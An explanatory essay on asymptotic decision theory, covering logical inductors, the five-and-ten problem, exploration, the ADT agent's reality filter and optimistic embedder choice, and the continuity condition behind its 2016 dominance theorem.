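# Asymptotic decision theory: continuity conditions and what learning agents converge to

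## Repeated decisions under logical uncertainty

Asymptotic decision theory (ADT) is a proposal for how a computer program should choose when it faces an endless series of decisions and cannot work out every consequence of its options before acting. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the theory of artificial agents, developed it in late 2016. An ADT agent estimates payoffs with a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, and its designers judge it by how well it does in the limit of infinitely many rounds. Their main theorem assumed continuity, meaning that agents that behave almost alike receive almost the same payoff. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, a restatement from 2018, changes several definitions, gives a counterexample to that theorem and calls basic questions about the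 theory's performance unsettled. Details of the 2016 version also come from the restatement and the comments under it.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) point out in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that the dominant theories of rational choice assume logical omniscience, which means that an agent facing a decision can perform all the relevant computations. No actual program can do this, and ADT starts from that difficulty. This limitation matters most when the environment contains computations about the agent, such as a copy of it or a predictor that analyzes its source code. The agent would then have to know its own output to know its payoff, but it has not finished computing that output.

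### Probabilities for mathematical facts

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes empirical from logical uncertainty with the example of a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows the program may be unsure of the output because a coin toss determined the input. This uncertainty is empirical, and they can remove it only by looking at the coin. They may also be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, and they have never worked it out. This uncertainty is logical, and they can remove it by thinking alone.

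Ordinary probability theory cannot represent logical uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is in fact a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", as it implies every other mathematical truth, so a perfect Bayesian reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum before doing any calculation.

A program that reasons about its own choice faces an even harder problem. If it is deterministic and will output *a*, then asking what would happen if it output *b* means assuming something mathematically impossible, and in classical logic anything follows from an impossible assumption.

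A logical inductor handles logical uncertainty by running a market. Every sentence φ has a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and the share's price $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$ on day *n* serves as the probability of φ. A slow *deductive process* releases a few more proven theorems each day. *Traders* are strategies that place orders based on the day and the price history. Only traders that a program can generate in polynomial time are considered.

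Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day and a trader buys one share a day. Once the sentence is proved, each share is worth a dollar, so the trader makes 50 cents a day from then on, having risked only a fixed sum beforehand. In general, a trader's total holdings can be valued each day under every assignment of true and false to sentences that respects the logical connectives and agrees with the theorems proved so far. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days and all such assignments, are bounded below but not above. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

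Under the definition, a trader can also profit from arbitrage between sentences that are never proved. A trader might buy ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in total, where neither sentence is provable but "φ or ψ" is. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, every remaining truth assignment makes at least one of the two true, so the shares are together worth at least $10.

### Why traders must be continuous

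It is not obvious that unexploitable prices exist, because the prices depend on the traders, whose trades depend on the prices. *Logical Induction* gives the example of a sentence χ that is true exactly when its price is below 50 cents. A trader that buys χ below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or above profits at every possible price.

The remedy is to require that a trader's orders vary continuously with prices. For example, a trader could demand 10 × (0.5 − *p*) shares at price *p*. It would buy one share at 40 cents, sell one at 60 cents, and do nothing at 50 cents. Any continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another makes no trade at some price in between.

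Extending the same idea to many sentences at once requires Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that every continuous map from a solid cube into itself leaves at least one point unmoved. The possible prices of *k* sentences fill a *k*-dimensional cube. The map adds to each price the trader's demand for that sentence at those prices, then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. It is continuous because the demand is. At a fixed point, the trader is either not trading a given sentence, buying it at $1, or selling it at $0, so the trader can't make money, whatever turns out to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues combine a growing list of traders into one "supertrader" and set each day's prices against it.

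Continuity also makes the paradox manageable. Suppose each day has its own sentence, equivalent to "my price today is below 80 cents". The prices of these sentences converge to 80 cents, ending up so close that no efficient trader can tell which side they will fall on. Requiring continuity amounts to letting traders see prices only with finite precision. The 2016 theorem in ADT put a similar restriction on environments, where it is much harder to justify as harmless.

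An agent needs expected payoffs as well as probabilities. For a quantity *X* between 0 and 1, the inductor's expectation on round *t* is

$$\mathbb{E}_t(X)=\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\frac{1}{t}\,\mathbb{P}_t\!\left(X>\tfrac{i}{t}\right).$$

On round 4, for example, the sum uses the prices of "*X* > 0", "*X* > ¼", "*X* > ½" and "*X* > ¾". If these are 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the expectation is 0.6. The more familiar method weights each interval by the probability that *X* lies in it. This can give a result outside the range from 0 to 1 before the inductor has learned that *X* has only one value.

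The guarantees for logical inductors concern the long run. For example, given an efficiently generated series of theorems, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches 1, even if its proof only appears much later. But there is no bound on how long this takes. A market that satisfies the logical induction criterion still satisfies it if every price is set to zero on day 23. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

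### An endless sequence of decisions

An inductor may be badly wrong on any particular day, so an agent that relies on it has no guarantee about any particular decision. ADT therefore deals with an infinite sequence of rounds, *t* = 1, 2, 3, and so on. On each round the agent picks an action from a finite set and receives a payoff $U_t$ between 0 and 1. By the next round, the deductive process reveals an interval containing $U_t$ rather than its exact value, which might have infinitely many digits and make it awkward for traders to settle their bets.

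Comparing two agents requires knowing what each would earn in the same environment. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* represents an environment by an *embedder*, a sequence of functions $F_t$ that take an action and return a payoff between 0 and 1, possibly with some randomness. If agents *a* and *b* choose $a_t$ and $b_t$ on round *t*, then *a* *dominates* *b* on *F* when

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(F_t(b_t)-F_t(a_t)\bigr)\le 0.$$

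The sum is *b*'s total lead after *T* rounds, and dividing it by *T* gives the average lead per round. Agent *a* dominates if that average is at most zero in the limit.

Suppose *a* earns 0 and *b* earns 1 on each of the first 1,000 rounds, and they earn the same after that. *b*'s average lead is 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million, and it tends to zero. So *a* dominates *b* despite losing the first 1,000 rounds, and *b* also dominates *a*, because dominance in this sense permits ties. Even infinitely many losses can average to zero in the limit if they are rare enough. An agent that loses 1 only on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has lost at most √*T* by round *T*, so its average loss is at most 1/√*T*, which tends to zero.

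Dominance is a lenient standard, as it must be for a learner, because any agent that begins in ignorance may make mistakes for a while, and nobody can say in advance how long a logical inductor will need. Dominance therefore doesn't protect against an early catastrophe. It does rule out repeating a mistake at a steady rate forever, which is what happens under one very natural way of using a logical inductor.

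### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent chooses in each round $t$ between taking $5 and taking $10. Its action is $A_t$, and its payoff $U_t$ is the amount it takes, divided by ten so that payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The agent uses the inductor to estimate the expected payoff conditional on each action, $\mathbb{E}_t(U_t\mid A_t=5)$ and $\mathbb{E}_t(U_t\mid A_t=10)$, and takes the amount with the higher estimate. It should take the $10, but *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a logical inductor with which it takes the $5 in every round.

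The conditional probability of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ. Traders can therefore bet on φ conditional on ψ by combining ordinary shares. To bet that the payoff will be $10 if the agent takes the $10, a trader buys one share of "$A_t=10$ and $U_t=10$" and sells *q* shares of "$A_t=10$", where *q* is the current conditional probability. The sale covers the price of the purchase, so the bet costs nothing to place. If the agent takes the $10, the trader wins if the payoff is $10 and loses otherwise. If the agent takes the $5, all the shares are worthless and the bet is void.

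Suppose one trader starts with most of the wealth in the market. It spends this on conditional bets that push the estimate for taking $5 to its correct value and the estimate for taking $10 below 5. The agent therefore takes the $5. The trader's bets about the $5 were accurate and its bets about the $10 are void, so it begins the next round with all its money. No other trader is rich enough to move the estimates much, and the same thing happens again.

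Some made-up prices show how an unexploitable market can contain such an error. Let "$A_t=10$" cost 0.001 and "$A_t=10$ and $U_t=10$" cost 0.0001. Both sentences are false, so both prices are nearly right. But the agent uses their ratio, 0.1, as the probability that taking $10 yields $10. If the only other possible payoff is zero, the conditional expectation is $1, so the agent prefers its $5. A better-informed trader could sell the first sentence and buy the second, but it would earn less than a tenth of a cent per pair, and less still as the market grows surer that the agent will take the $5. Traders therefore have a strong incentive to correct the prices but hardly any to correct their ratio.

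*Logical Induction* shows that prices conditional on ψ form a logical inductor for the original theory with ψ added as an axiom. This theorem doesn't help when ψ is "$A_t=10$" and the agent provably took the $5, because the enlarged theory is then contradictory. Eventually no assignment of truth values remains under which to value traders' holdings, so the logical induction criterion doesn't constrain the conditional prices.

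In terms of dominance, this is the worst possible result in this game. "Always take the $10" earns $5 more than the agent on every round, so its average lead stays at $5 (0.5 on the payoff scale).

The essay only claims that *some* logical inductor behaves like this, and a commenter asked whether the rich trader is representative of the difficulty or a contrived case. Someone replied that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, which pushes researchers toward worst cases. They expected such cases to correspond to real problems but admitted that the question is difficult. Another commenter noted that this example is easy to fix with an inductor that is always propositionally consistent and gives probability 1 to whatever has already been proven, because "if the agent takes 10, the payoff is 10" is easy to prove. That fix helps little when the agent cannot prove the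 link between action and payoff in the time available and has to learn it from experience, which is the situation logical inductors are meant for.

### Testing an action or inserting it

Bets on an action the agent never takes are never settled, so one fix is to make the agent take that action occasionally. Under *forced exploration*, the agent takes every action with some small probability ε, using pseudorandom choices that the inductor cannot predict. The bets about taking the $10 are then settled repeatedly, the rich trader loses money on them, and the estimate rises to its true value. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent eventually takes the $10 on all but at most a fraction ε of rounds.

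The agent must actually take each action with probability at least ε; it is not enough for the market to assign each action a probability that high. The commenter who had asked about the rich trader suggested endowing new traders to keep the market's probabilities above ε, but a trader loses no money on a void bet, however likely its condition once seemed.

With ε at 1 percent, exploration may lose the agent in this game $5 on one round in a hundred, a permanent average loss of 5 cents a round. By the formula above, the agent then fails to dominate "always take the $10". Letting the exploration rate fall over time, for example as 1/*t*, would bring the average loss to zero, but each test of a bad action would still do its full harm, which could be fatal if the action is driving off a cliff. Exploration also gives misleading evidence when something in the environment predicts the agent's choice,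 a failure that ADT's designers had particularly in mind.

ADT estimates $\mathbb{E}_t(F_t(10))$, the expected output of the environment function $F_t$ when given the action 10, instead of the expected payoff conditional on the agent's own action being 10. The definition of dominance already treated the environment as a function to compare two agents from outside, and an agent can do the same when choosing its own action. In the five-and-ten problem, $F_t(x)=x$, so $F_t(10)=10$ is a mathematical fact that the deductive process can establish whether or not the agent ever takes the $10. Bets on this value always settle, so a trader that held its price down would lose money every round, and the agent learns the right value without ever testing the action. Even when $F_t(10)$ is too slow to calculate before acting, the inductor can estimate it.

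The agent also has to know which function it is in. Let *G* be a second embedder that returns 5 for the action 5 and 0 for the action 10. An agent that trusts *G* takes the $5 every round and receives $5, as *G* predicts. *F* fits these observations equally well. Inserting actions into a given model determines what an untaken action would yield in that model, but data about the action taken cannot distinguish between models that differ only on the other actions. The agent therefore also needs a rule for choosing among such models.

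## How the asymptotic decision theory agent chooses

ADT first discards every embedder that gives the wrong payoff for the agent's expected behaviour, then acts on whichever remaining embedder offers the highest payoff. Suppose an agent in the five-and-ten problem has been taking the $5. It keeps both the embedder in which the $10 is worth $10 and the one in which it is worth nothing, since both give the right payoff for taking the $5. It could earn $10 under the first but only $5 under the second, so it acts on the first and takes the $10. It then discards the second embedder, which wrongly gives a payoff of zero for taking the $10.

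A commenter who helped invent ADT says it came some months after the first agents built on logical inductors. Those agents relied on forced exploration and followed *evidential decision theory* (EDT), which rates each action by its expected payoff given that the agent takes it. Researchers then set ADT aside "for quite a while", according to *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, because they believed that two ADT agents would crash into each other in the game of chicken. Alex Appel published this restatement of the theory on 27 September 2018, partly to rebut that belief.

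### One round, step by step

Appel's agent needs four inputs: a finite list $\mathcal{A}$ of candidate agents, a finite list $\mathcal{E}$ of embedders, a sequence of tolerances $\delta_1,\delta_2,\dots$ that falls to zero, and a logical inductor. A candidate agent can be as simple as "always take action *a*". It must be computable because ADT may have to copy it on any round. The list of embedders must be finite because optimism can make the agent fail when there are infinitely many.

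The inductor must also have *fast feedback*, meaning that the payoff interval arrives by the next round. Bets on the payoff then settle almost at once. If settlement took longer, traders would accumulate unsettled bets, and the logical induction criterion values a trader's holdings under the worst outcome still possible.

On each round the agent first asks what it would do if a given embedder *F* were true. It looks up the inductor's expectation of the payoff in *F* for each candidate agent *c*, and takes the action of the candidate with the highest one:

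$$\mathrm{am}^F_t=c^*_t,\qquad c^*=\arg\max_{c\in\mathcal{A}}\ \mathbb{E}_t\bigl(F_t(c_t)\bigr).$$

The agent that always does this is the *argmax agent* of *F*. There is one for every embedder on the list.

The second step is the *reality filter*. For each embedder, the agent compares two expectations:

$$R^F_t=\mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_t}\Bigl(\bigl|\mathbb{E}_t(F_t(\mathrm{ADT}_t))-\mathbb{E}_t(U_t)\bigr|<\delta_t\Bigr).$$

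The first is the payoff in *F* for whatever ADT does this round, and the second is the payoff the inductor expects in reality. The symbol $\mathrm{ADT}_t$ stands for the agent's own output, which it is still computing. The agent avoids an infinite regress because it never simulates itself. Its code contains a description of itself, and the inductor assigns probabilities to claims about the program described, just as it does to claims about a distant digit of π.

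$\mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_t}$ is a softened yes-or-no test. A sharp test would give 1 if the gap between the two expectations is below $\delta_t$ and 0 otherwise. A soft one passes continuously from 1 to 0. The simplest version falls in a straight line, from 1 when the gap is zero to 0 when the gap reaches $\delta_t$:

$$R^F_t=\max\Bigl(0,\ 1-\frac{\text{gap}}{\delta_t}\Bigr).$$

With a tolerance of 0.06, a gap of 0.03 would give 0.5. The gradual cutoff is useful in proofs about ADT, where imaginary traders bet on whether the agent will use a particular embedder. *Logical Induction* requires traders' orders to vary continuously with prices, so the traders can respond to a gradual cutoff but not a sharp one.

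Finally, the agent multiplies each embedder's filter value by the payoff that its argmax agent can expect in it, picks the embedder with the highest product, and does what that embedder's argmax agent does:

$$\hat F=\arg\max_{F\in\mathcal{E}}\ R^F_t\cdot\mathbb{E}_t\bigl(F_t(\mathrm{am}^F_t)\bigr),\qquad \mathrm{ADT}_t=\mathrm{am}^{\hat F}_t.$$

With two embedders and two candidates, the agent looks up nine expectations: four for the candidates, two for itself in the embedders, one for the real payoff and two for the argmax agents. It looks up the last two separately because an argmax agent, although it always copies a candidate, can have a lower expected payoff than every candidate it copies if the environment contains a prediction of the argmax agent.

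An embedder that fails the filter completely scores zero. If all of them do, the formula cannot rank them. The formula also counts only the current round's payoff, so ADT cannot accept a loss now for a later gain.

The agent chooses the most favourable embedder because, Appel argues, overestimates correct themselves. If the embedder is right, the agent gets the high payoff. If it is wrong, the agent receives less than the embedder predicted, and the embedder becomes less likely to pass the filter. An agent that undervalued a good embedder would have no such chance to discover its mistake, as happened to the agent that never took the $10.

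### Whether the true embedder passes

This procedure is of little use unless the true embedder passes the filter when it is on the list. Theorem 1 of Appel's write-up addresses this. If the real payoff on every round comes from running $F_t(\mathrm{ADT}_t)$ with random bits, then

$$\mathbb{E}_t(F_t(\mathrm{ADT}_t))-\mathbb{E}_t(U_t)\ \to\ 0.$$

The theorem needs a proof because the first quantity is an average over all possible values of the random bits, while the second depends on the bits that actually came up. For example, if the payoff is 1 when a fair coin lands heads and 0 when it lands tails, the average payoff is 0.5, but the payoff in a single round is never 0.5.

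The proof adapts a trading strategy from *Logical Induction*. Suppose that on infinitely many rounds the inductor prices the embedder's payoff at 0.6 and the real payoff at 0.5. A trader can sell the first and buy the second, which brings in 0.1 per share. It could lose money on a single round, since the real payoff may be 0, so it spreads one share over many rounds. If it trades 1/10,000 of a share on each of 10,000 such rounds, it owes 0.5 in total on what it sold and receives the proportion of heads on what it bought. That proportion typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.005, so the trader keeps nearly all of its 0.1.

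The full proof uses an infinite sequence of such sub-traders, each trading one share in total. By the law of large numbers, all but finitely many make a profit, and the proof drops the exceptions. A lemma in *Logical Induction* then combines the profitable sub-traders into one trader that exploits the market, which contradicts the definition of a logical inductor. If the embedder's payoff is the underpriced one, the same argument works with buying and selling swapped.

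However, the theorem gives no rate of convergence, so the tolerance may shrink faster than the gap. Suppose the gap for the true embedder fell as 1/(2√*t*) and the tolerance fell as 1/*t*. On round 100 the gap would be 0.05 and the tolerance 0.01, so the true embedder would fail on that round and every later one, even though the gap tends to zero as the theorem requires. In *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, a follow-up from October 2018, Appel calls this the largest obstacle to extending the theory and suspects that the tolerance might have to fall "uncomputably slow". In that case, no program could supply a suitable sequence of tolerances.

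### How the 2016 version differed

*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* describes the two parts of the original version, SADT and DDT. SADT received a single embedder and imitated whichever strategy did best in it, like Appel's argmax agent. DDT learned which embedder to give SADT by choosing optimistically among those that might be equivalent to the real problem. Appel kept these two roles but changed much else.

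| | 2016 version | 2018 version |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent outputs | A probability distribution over actions | An action, which may be to consult a random-number generator in the environment |
| How it chooses among candidates | A continuous "soft" argmax, which mixes candidates of equal value | An ordinary argmax, which copies the candidate with the highest expected payoff |
| Accuracy | A parameter ε, fixed for each agent; the results concern the limit as ε goes to zero, after time has gone to infinity | A tolerance $\delta_t$ that shrinks from round to round within one agent |
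| Requirements for candidates | Each settles to a single distribution over actions | Each is computable |
| Requirements for embedders | Continuous, with a single limiting payoff for every convergent agent | Random functions whose distribution of payoffs a program can approximate |

Appel disliked letting agents output distributions because doing so assumes that an agent can randomize perfectly. In practice, an agent has to consult some device to choose randomly, and other things in its environment may be correlated with the device's output. In the 2018 version, consulting the device is one of the agent's available actions.

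The difference in accuracy affects which problems one can state. The 2016 optimality argument is about a limit of agents, one for each value of ε. There may be no program that computes this limit, in which case an environment can't contain a copy of the limiting agent or a predictor that runs it, though it can contain an agent with a particular ε written into its code. The 2018 agent is a single program, so an environment can contain an exact copy of it.

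The convergence requirements made the 2016 version very narrow. Appel points out that even predicting a sequence of bits did not meet them. If the bits keep alternating, the payoff of "always guess 1" alternates between 1 and 0 and never converges. Appel dropped these requirements, but the only general guarantee offered without them in September 2018 was a conjecture. The 2016 dominance theorem also turned out to be false.

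### A false embedder that keeps coming back

A small example shows how the filter and the optimistic choice interact. The example and its calculations are not from the ADT literature. Suppose action *a* yields 0.6 and action *b* yields 0.3, and the true embedder *G* gives these values. A false embedder *H* also gives 0.6 for *a* but gives 0.9 for *b*. The candidates are "always *a*" and "always *b*". The argmax agent of *G* therefore takes *a* and expects 0.6, and the argmax agent of *H* takes *b* and expects 0.9.

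Let *p* be the inductor's probability that ADT takes *b* on this round, and suppose the inductor has already learned what each action pays. Then

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_t(H_t(\mathrm{ADT}_t))&=0.6(1-p)+0.9p=0.6+0.3p,\\ \mathbb{E}_t(U_t)&=0.6(1-p)+0.3p=0.6-0.3p,\end{aligned}$$

and the gap is 0.6*p*. With a sharp filter, *H* passes when *p* is less than $\delta_t/0.6$. Whenever it passes, its 0.9 beats the 0.6 of *G* and the agent takes *b*. Whenever it fails, the agent takes *a*. The agent therefore takes *b* exactly when it is sufficiently unlikely to take *b*.

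This has the same structure as the sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 80 cents. If the tolerance stayed fixed at 0.06, the threshold would be 10 percent. If the price of "ADT takes *b*" were above that, the agent would take *a*, and a trader could profit by selling shares. If the price were below it, the agent would take *b*, and a trader could profit by buying them. So the price would settle near 10 percent. The agent would take *b* on about one round in ten, since at any other frequency a trader could make money by always buying or always selling.

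A soft filter lowers this rate. With the straight-line version, the score of *H* is $0.9\,(1-0.6p/\delta_t)$, which exceeds 0.6 only if $p < \delta_t/1.8$. At a tolerance of 0.06, the agent would take *b* in about one round in thirty.

The agent loses 0.3 each time it takes *b* instead of *a*, so the expected loss per round is about $\delta_t/2$ with the sharp filter and $\delta_t/6$ with the soft one. If the tolerance is $1/\sqrt{t}$, an agent with the sharp filter takes *b* about 330 times in the first 10,000 rounds, for an average loss of about 0.01 per round. The loss per round goes to zero as the tolerance does, so ADT dominates "always *a*" in this environment.

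These exact rates assume that the inductor's errors are much smaller than the tolerance, which isn't guaranteed. But the conclusion that *b* becomes rare needs only a much weaker assumption. Eventually the tolerance is so small that *H* fails whenever *p* is above, for example, 1 percent. If *G* passes, the agent then takes *a*, and a trader who sells shares in *b* for more than a cent each is certain to profit. The price therefore can't stay above 1 percent or keep returning there, and the same reasoning applies to any other positive probability. The argument requires *G* to pass, so it doesn't hold if the tolerance shrinks so fast that the true embedder fails too.

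*H* can pass again even after hundreds of rounds in which *b* yielded 0.3, because the filter compares expectations for the current round and keeps no record of an embedder's past mistakes. When the agent will almost certainly take *a*, an error about *b* hardly affects these expectations.

### Stricter filters

*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* argues that the filter tests the wrong thing. An embedder should match reality for the policy that the agent ends up selecting, not just for the ADT agent as a whole. A comment under the essay suggests requiring

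$$\mathbb{E}(F(\pi))=\mathbb{E}(F(\mathrm{ADT}))=\mathbb{E}(U),$$

at least approximately, where π is the policy that the agent would choose if it used *F*. This would get rid of *H* for good. The policy for *H* is to take *b*, for which *H* gives 0.9, and the real payoff is never above 0.6.

But suppose that *H* is true and *G* is false, and that the agent has so far been taking *a*. It expects a real payoff of 0.6. *H* gives 0.9 for *b*, so it fails the new test even though it is the true embedder. *G* passes, and the agent goes on taking *a* and getting 0.3 less than it could on every round. Appel's filter avoids this problem because *H*, when true, passes whatever the agent does and has the highest score, so the agent takes *b*. The essay itself suggests that the proposed test might turn ADT into something like the older logical-inductor agents, which estimate payoffs conditional on their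 own actions. In this example, the test does bring back their problem with the $10.

Appel's own amendment is more conservative. It looks separately at each embedder *F* that ADT might use this round, and requires of an embedder *E* that

$$\sum_{F\in\mathcal{E}}\mathbb{P}_t(\mathrm{ADT}_t=\mathrm{am}^F_t)\cdot\Bigl|\mathbb{E}_t\bigl(E_t(\mathrm{ADT}_t)\mid \mathrm{ADT}_t=\mathrm{am}^F_t\bigr)-\mathbb{E}_t\bigl(U_t\mid \mathrm{ADT}_t=\mathrm{am}^F_t\bigr)\Bigr|<\delta_t.$$

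The amended filter prevents errors from cancelling. Suppose an embedder assigns 0.8 to *a* and 0.1 to *b*, the true payoffs are 0.6 and 0.3, and the agent is equally likely to take either action. The embedder is 0.2 too high on *a* and 0.2 too low on *b*, so its overall prediction of 0.45 is correct and it passes the original filter. Under the amended filter, the two errors average 0.2.

*H* does no worse under the amendment. It is right about *a* and wrong by 0.6 about *b*, so the sum is again 0.6*p*. Removing the factor *p* would test the conditional expectations directly, but the expected payoff conditional on a very unlikely action may be nonsense, as it was in the market with one rich trader. Appel keeps the factor because a conditional expectation is unreliable only when its condition is improbable, and the factor then gives it little weight. This protects against unreliable expectations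 but allows occasional losses to *H*.

Appel used this filter and a second one to prove a version of the September conjecture, in which the agent's average loss relative to the argmax agent of the true embedder goes to zero. The second filter compares inserting an action into an embedder with inserting ADT itself and conditioning on ADT taking that action. The theorem assumes that the true embedder passes both filters, and that the inductor's average errors about the real payoff and about the argmax agent's payoff go to zero. It therefore leaves open how to choose a tolerance under which the true embedder passes.

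### Exploration without an exploration rule

Abram Demski, who proposed a related theory in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, calls ADT "an epsilon-exploration approach". Appel lists not needing exploration steps as an advantage of ADT. Demski was writing before the 2018 restatement, so he and Appel had different versions in mind, but that doesn't fully explain their disagreement. If the 2016 version's accuracy parameter served as the tolerance of its filter, an agent with a fixed ε would be drawn to *b* in the same way, and at a rate that never fell.

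The example supports Demski's description of the agent as one that keeps taking an inferior action at a low rate set by its accuracy setting. The mechanism is also nearly the same as a standard way to make a logical-inductor agent explore, in which the agent takes an action whenever the inductor's probability for that action falls below ε. With the sharp filter, having *H* on the list makes ADT follow this rule for *b*, with $\delta_t/0.6$ in place of ε. Some trials of *b* are also necessary to tell *G* from *H*, since the two do not differ on *a*. Once the inductor has learned that *b* yields 0.3, further trials are a waste.

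Appel is right that the algorithm contains no separate exploration rule. ADT tries an action only if some embedder that passes the filter makes it look best. Suppose there were a third action, driving off a cliff, to which both *G* and *H* gave a payoff of zero. An agent forced to explore would still try it occasionally, but ADT would not. How safe this is depends on which embedders are on the list, since a single one that gave driving off the cliff a payoff of 0.95 would be enough to make the agent try it.

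A forced explorer rates an action by the payoffs from its trials, which can mislead it when the environment contains a predictor. ADT instead uses trials to reject embedders, and rates the action by inserting it into those that remain. Appel says that doing without exploration matters because "counterfactuals are not conditionals", meaning that the payoff an action would bring can differ from the payoff on the occasions when the agent takes it.

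## The continuity condition and the matching game that breaks the dominance theorem

The 2016 dominance theorem is about SADT, the part of the original ADT that receives a single embedder and imitates whichever candidates do best in it. According to the theorem, SADT dominates every candidate on its list. But no agent can do well in every environment. For example, the discussion thread *is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* mentions environments that punish all agents, however well they reason, except "alphabetical decision theorists", who choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. A dominance theorem needs a condition that excludes such environments, and the 2016 paper used continuity.

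### Equal pay for equal behaviour

In the 2016 version, an embedder could take a whole agent as its input. For example, *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* describes one that uses the agent it receives as both players of a game. With nothing more said, an embedder could also inspect the agent's source code and pay accordingly. The continuity condition prevents this. As Appel recalled it in the comments under *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, an embedder *F* must treat any two agents *A* and *B* so that

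$$\mathbb{E}_t\bigl(|A_t-B_t|\bigr)<\delta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_t\bigl(|F_t(A_t)-F_t(B_t)|\bigr)<\varepsilon.$$

$A_t$ and $B_t$ are the agents' probability distributions over actions on round *t*, and $|A_t-B_t|$ is the distance between them. With two actions, the distance is the difference in the probability of either one, so agents that take *a* with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6 are 0.1 apart. For any tolerated difference in payoff ε > 0, however small, there must be a δ > 0 such that if the expected distance between the agents is within δ, their expected payoffs are within ε of each other.

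Let *p* be the probability with which an agent takes *a*. An embedder whose payoff is *p* satisfies the condition with δ = ε. A much steeper embedder, whose payoff rises linearly from 0 to 1 as *p* goes from 0.499 to 0.501, also satisfies it, with δ = ε/500. An embedder whose payoff is 1 if *p* is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise violates the condition, because agents on either side of the threshold can be arbitrarily close and still receive payoffs that differ by 1. An embedder that gives one program 1 and another 0 when both are known always to take *a* also violates it. One argument that ADT crashes in the game of chicken relies on an embedder of this last kind.

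A comment in *is agent simulates predictor a fair problem*, which cites ADT as a formal notion of fairness, gives a reason to expect environments to ignore source code. If the agent faces a predictor that is itself a logical inductor over many rounds, the predictor learns the agent's policy from its past actions, whatever program produced them, so only the policy affects the payoff. This is a good argument for giving equal payoffs to agents that act identically, but a weaker one for giving almost equal payoffs to agents that act almost identically. A predictor that has learned the policy may still fill a box only if it puts the probability of some action above one half, so a small change in the policy can change the payoff a lot.

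Whoever builds a logical inductor can simply refuse orders from discontinuous traders. The designer of an agent has no such control over the environment.

### What else the theorem assumed

The 2016 theorem also required every candidate agent to be convergent, meaning that its distribution over actions approaches a limit. An agent that always takes *a* is convergent, and so is one that takes *b* with probability 1/*t* on round *t*, but an agent that alternates between *a* and *b* is not. The embedder, in turn, had to give every convergent agent a payoff that approaches a limit.

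Because of these two requirements, the proof only has to compare the candidates' limiting payoffs, one number each, instead of infinite sequences. Continuity also makes this number depend only on the distribution that the agent approaches. If two convergent agents approach the same distribution, their behavior eventually becomes arbitrarily similar, so their payoffs must approach the same value. In the long run, the embedder amounts to a continuous function from distributions to payoffs.

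SADT had to choose among the candidates with a soft argmax, a continuous substitute for picking the one with the highest estimate. One such function subtracts a small number η from the highest estimate to get a cutoff, then weights each candidate by how far its estimate exceeds the cutoff. Candidates below the cutoff get no weight. With η = 0.05 and estimates of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.60, the cutoff is 0.75 and the weights are 0.05, 0.04 and 0. SADT would act like the 0.80 candidate with probability 5/9 and like the 0.79 candidate with probability 4/9.

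SADT uses a soft argmax so that it will itself converge. Suppose "always take *a*" and "always take *b*" both have a limiting payoff of 1. The inductor's estimates might be 0.9991 and 0.9993 on one round and the reverse on the next. An ordinary argmax would switch candidates whenever the estimates changed order, so the agent might never settle. In that case, the assumption about convergent agents would not apply to its payoff. With the soft argmax, the two weights become nearly equal as the estimates approach each other, so SADT's distribution settles at an even mixture.

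### Why the theorem does not cover alternating bits

These assumptions exclude some very easy problems, such as Appel's bit prediction example. Suppose the bits alternate 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., and the payoff is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The payoff of "always guess 1" never converges, so the embedder violates the requirement on payoffs. The agent that guesses 1, 0, 1, 0, ... is right every round, but its behaviour never settles, so it cannot be on the list of candidates. An agent that guesses at random is convergent and has an expected payoff of 0.5 every round. Even if it is the only candidate, the theorem doesn't apply, because the embedder must give every convergent agent a convergent payoff, including those not on the list.

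The inductor can easily learn a pattern as simple as alternation, so it does not cause this problem. According to *New paper* (2016), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of logical induction, logical inductors can predict sequences, and in doing so they dominate the universal semimeasure, a theoretical predictor that takes every computable pattern into account. "Dominate" here means, unlike in ADT, that the inductor gives any sequence at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the universal semimeasure gives it.

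SADT would solve this problem if run with only the two candidates "always guess 1" and "always guess 0". Once the inductor has learned the pattern, the first candidate has an estimate near 1 on odd rounds and near 0 on even rounds, and the second has the reverse. SADT copies whichever is about to be right, so it earns 1 on nearly every round, while each candidate averages 0.5. The definition of dominance still applies here because it compares average payoffs, and only the proof requires the payoffs themselves to converge.

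Whether a problem qualifies can depend on how the actions are described. Suppose the agent chooses between "repeat the previous bit" and "change it" instead of guessing 1 or 0. On the alternating sequence, always changing is a convergent way to behave and earns 1 every time, while always repeating earns 0, so the sequence meets the requirements. The sequence 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 still doesn't, because always changing earns 1 on two rounds out of three and 0 on the third. Labeling the actions "guess right" and "guess wrong" would make any sequence qualify, but an agent can't carry out "guess right" unless it has already solved the problem.

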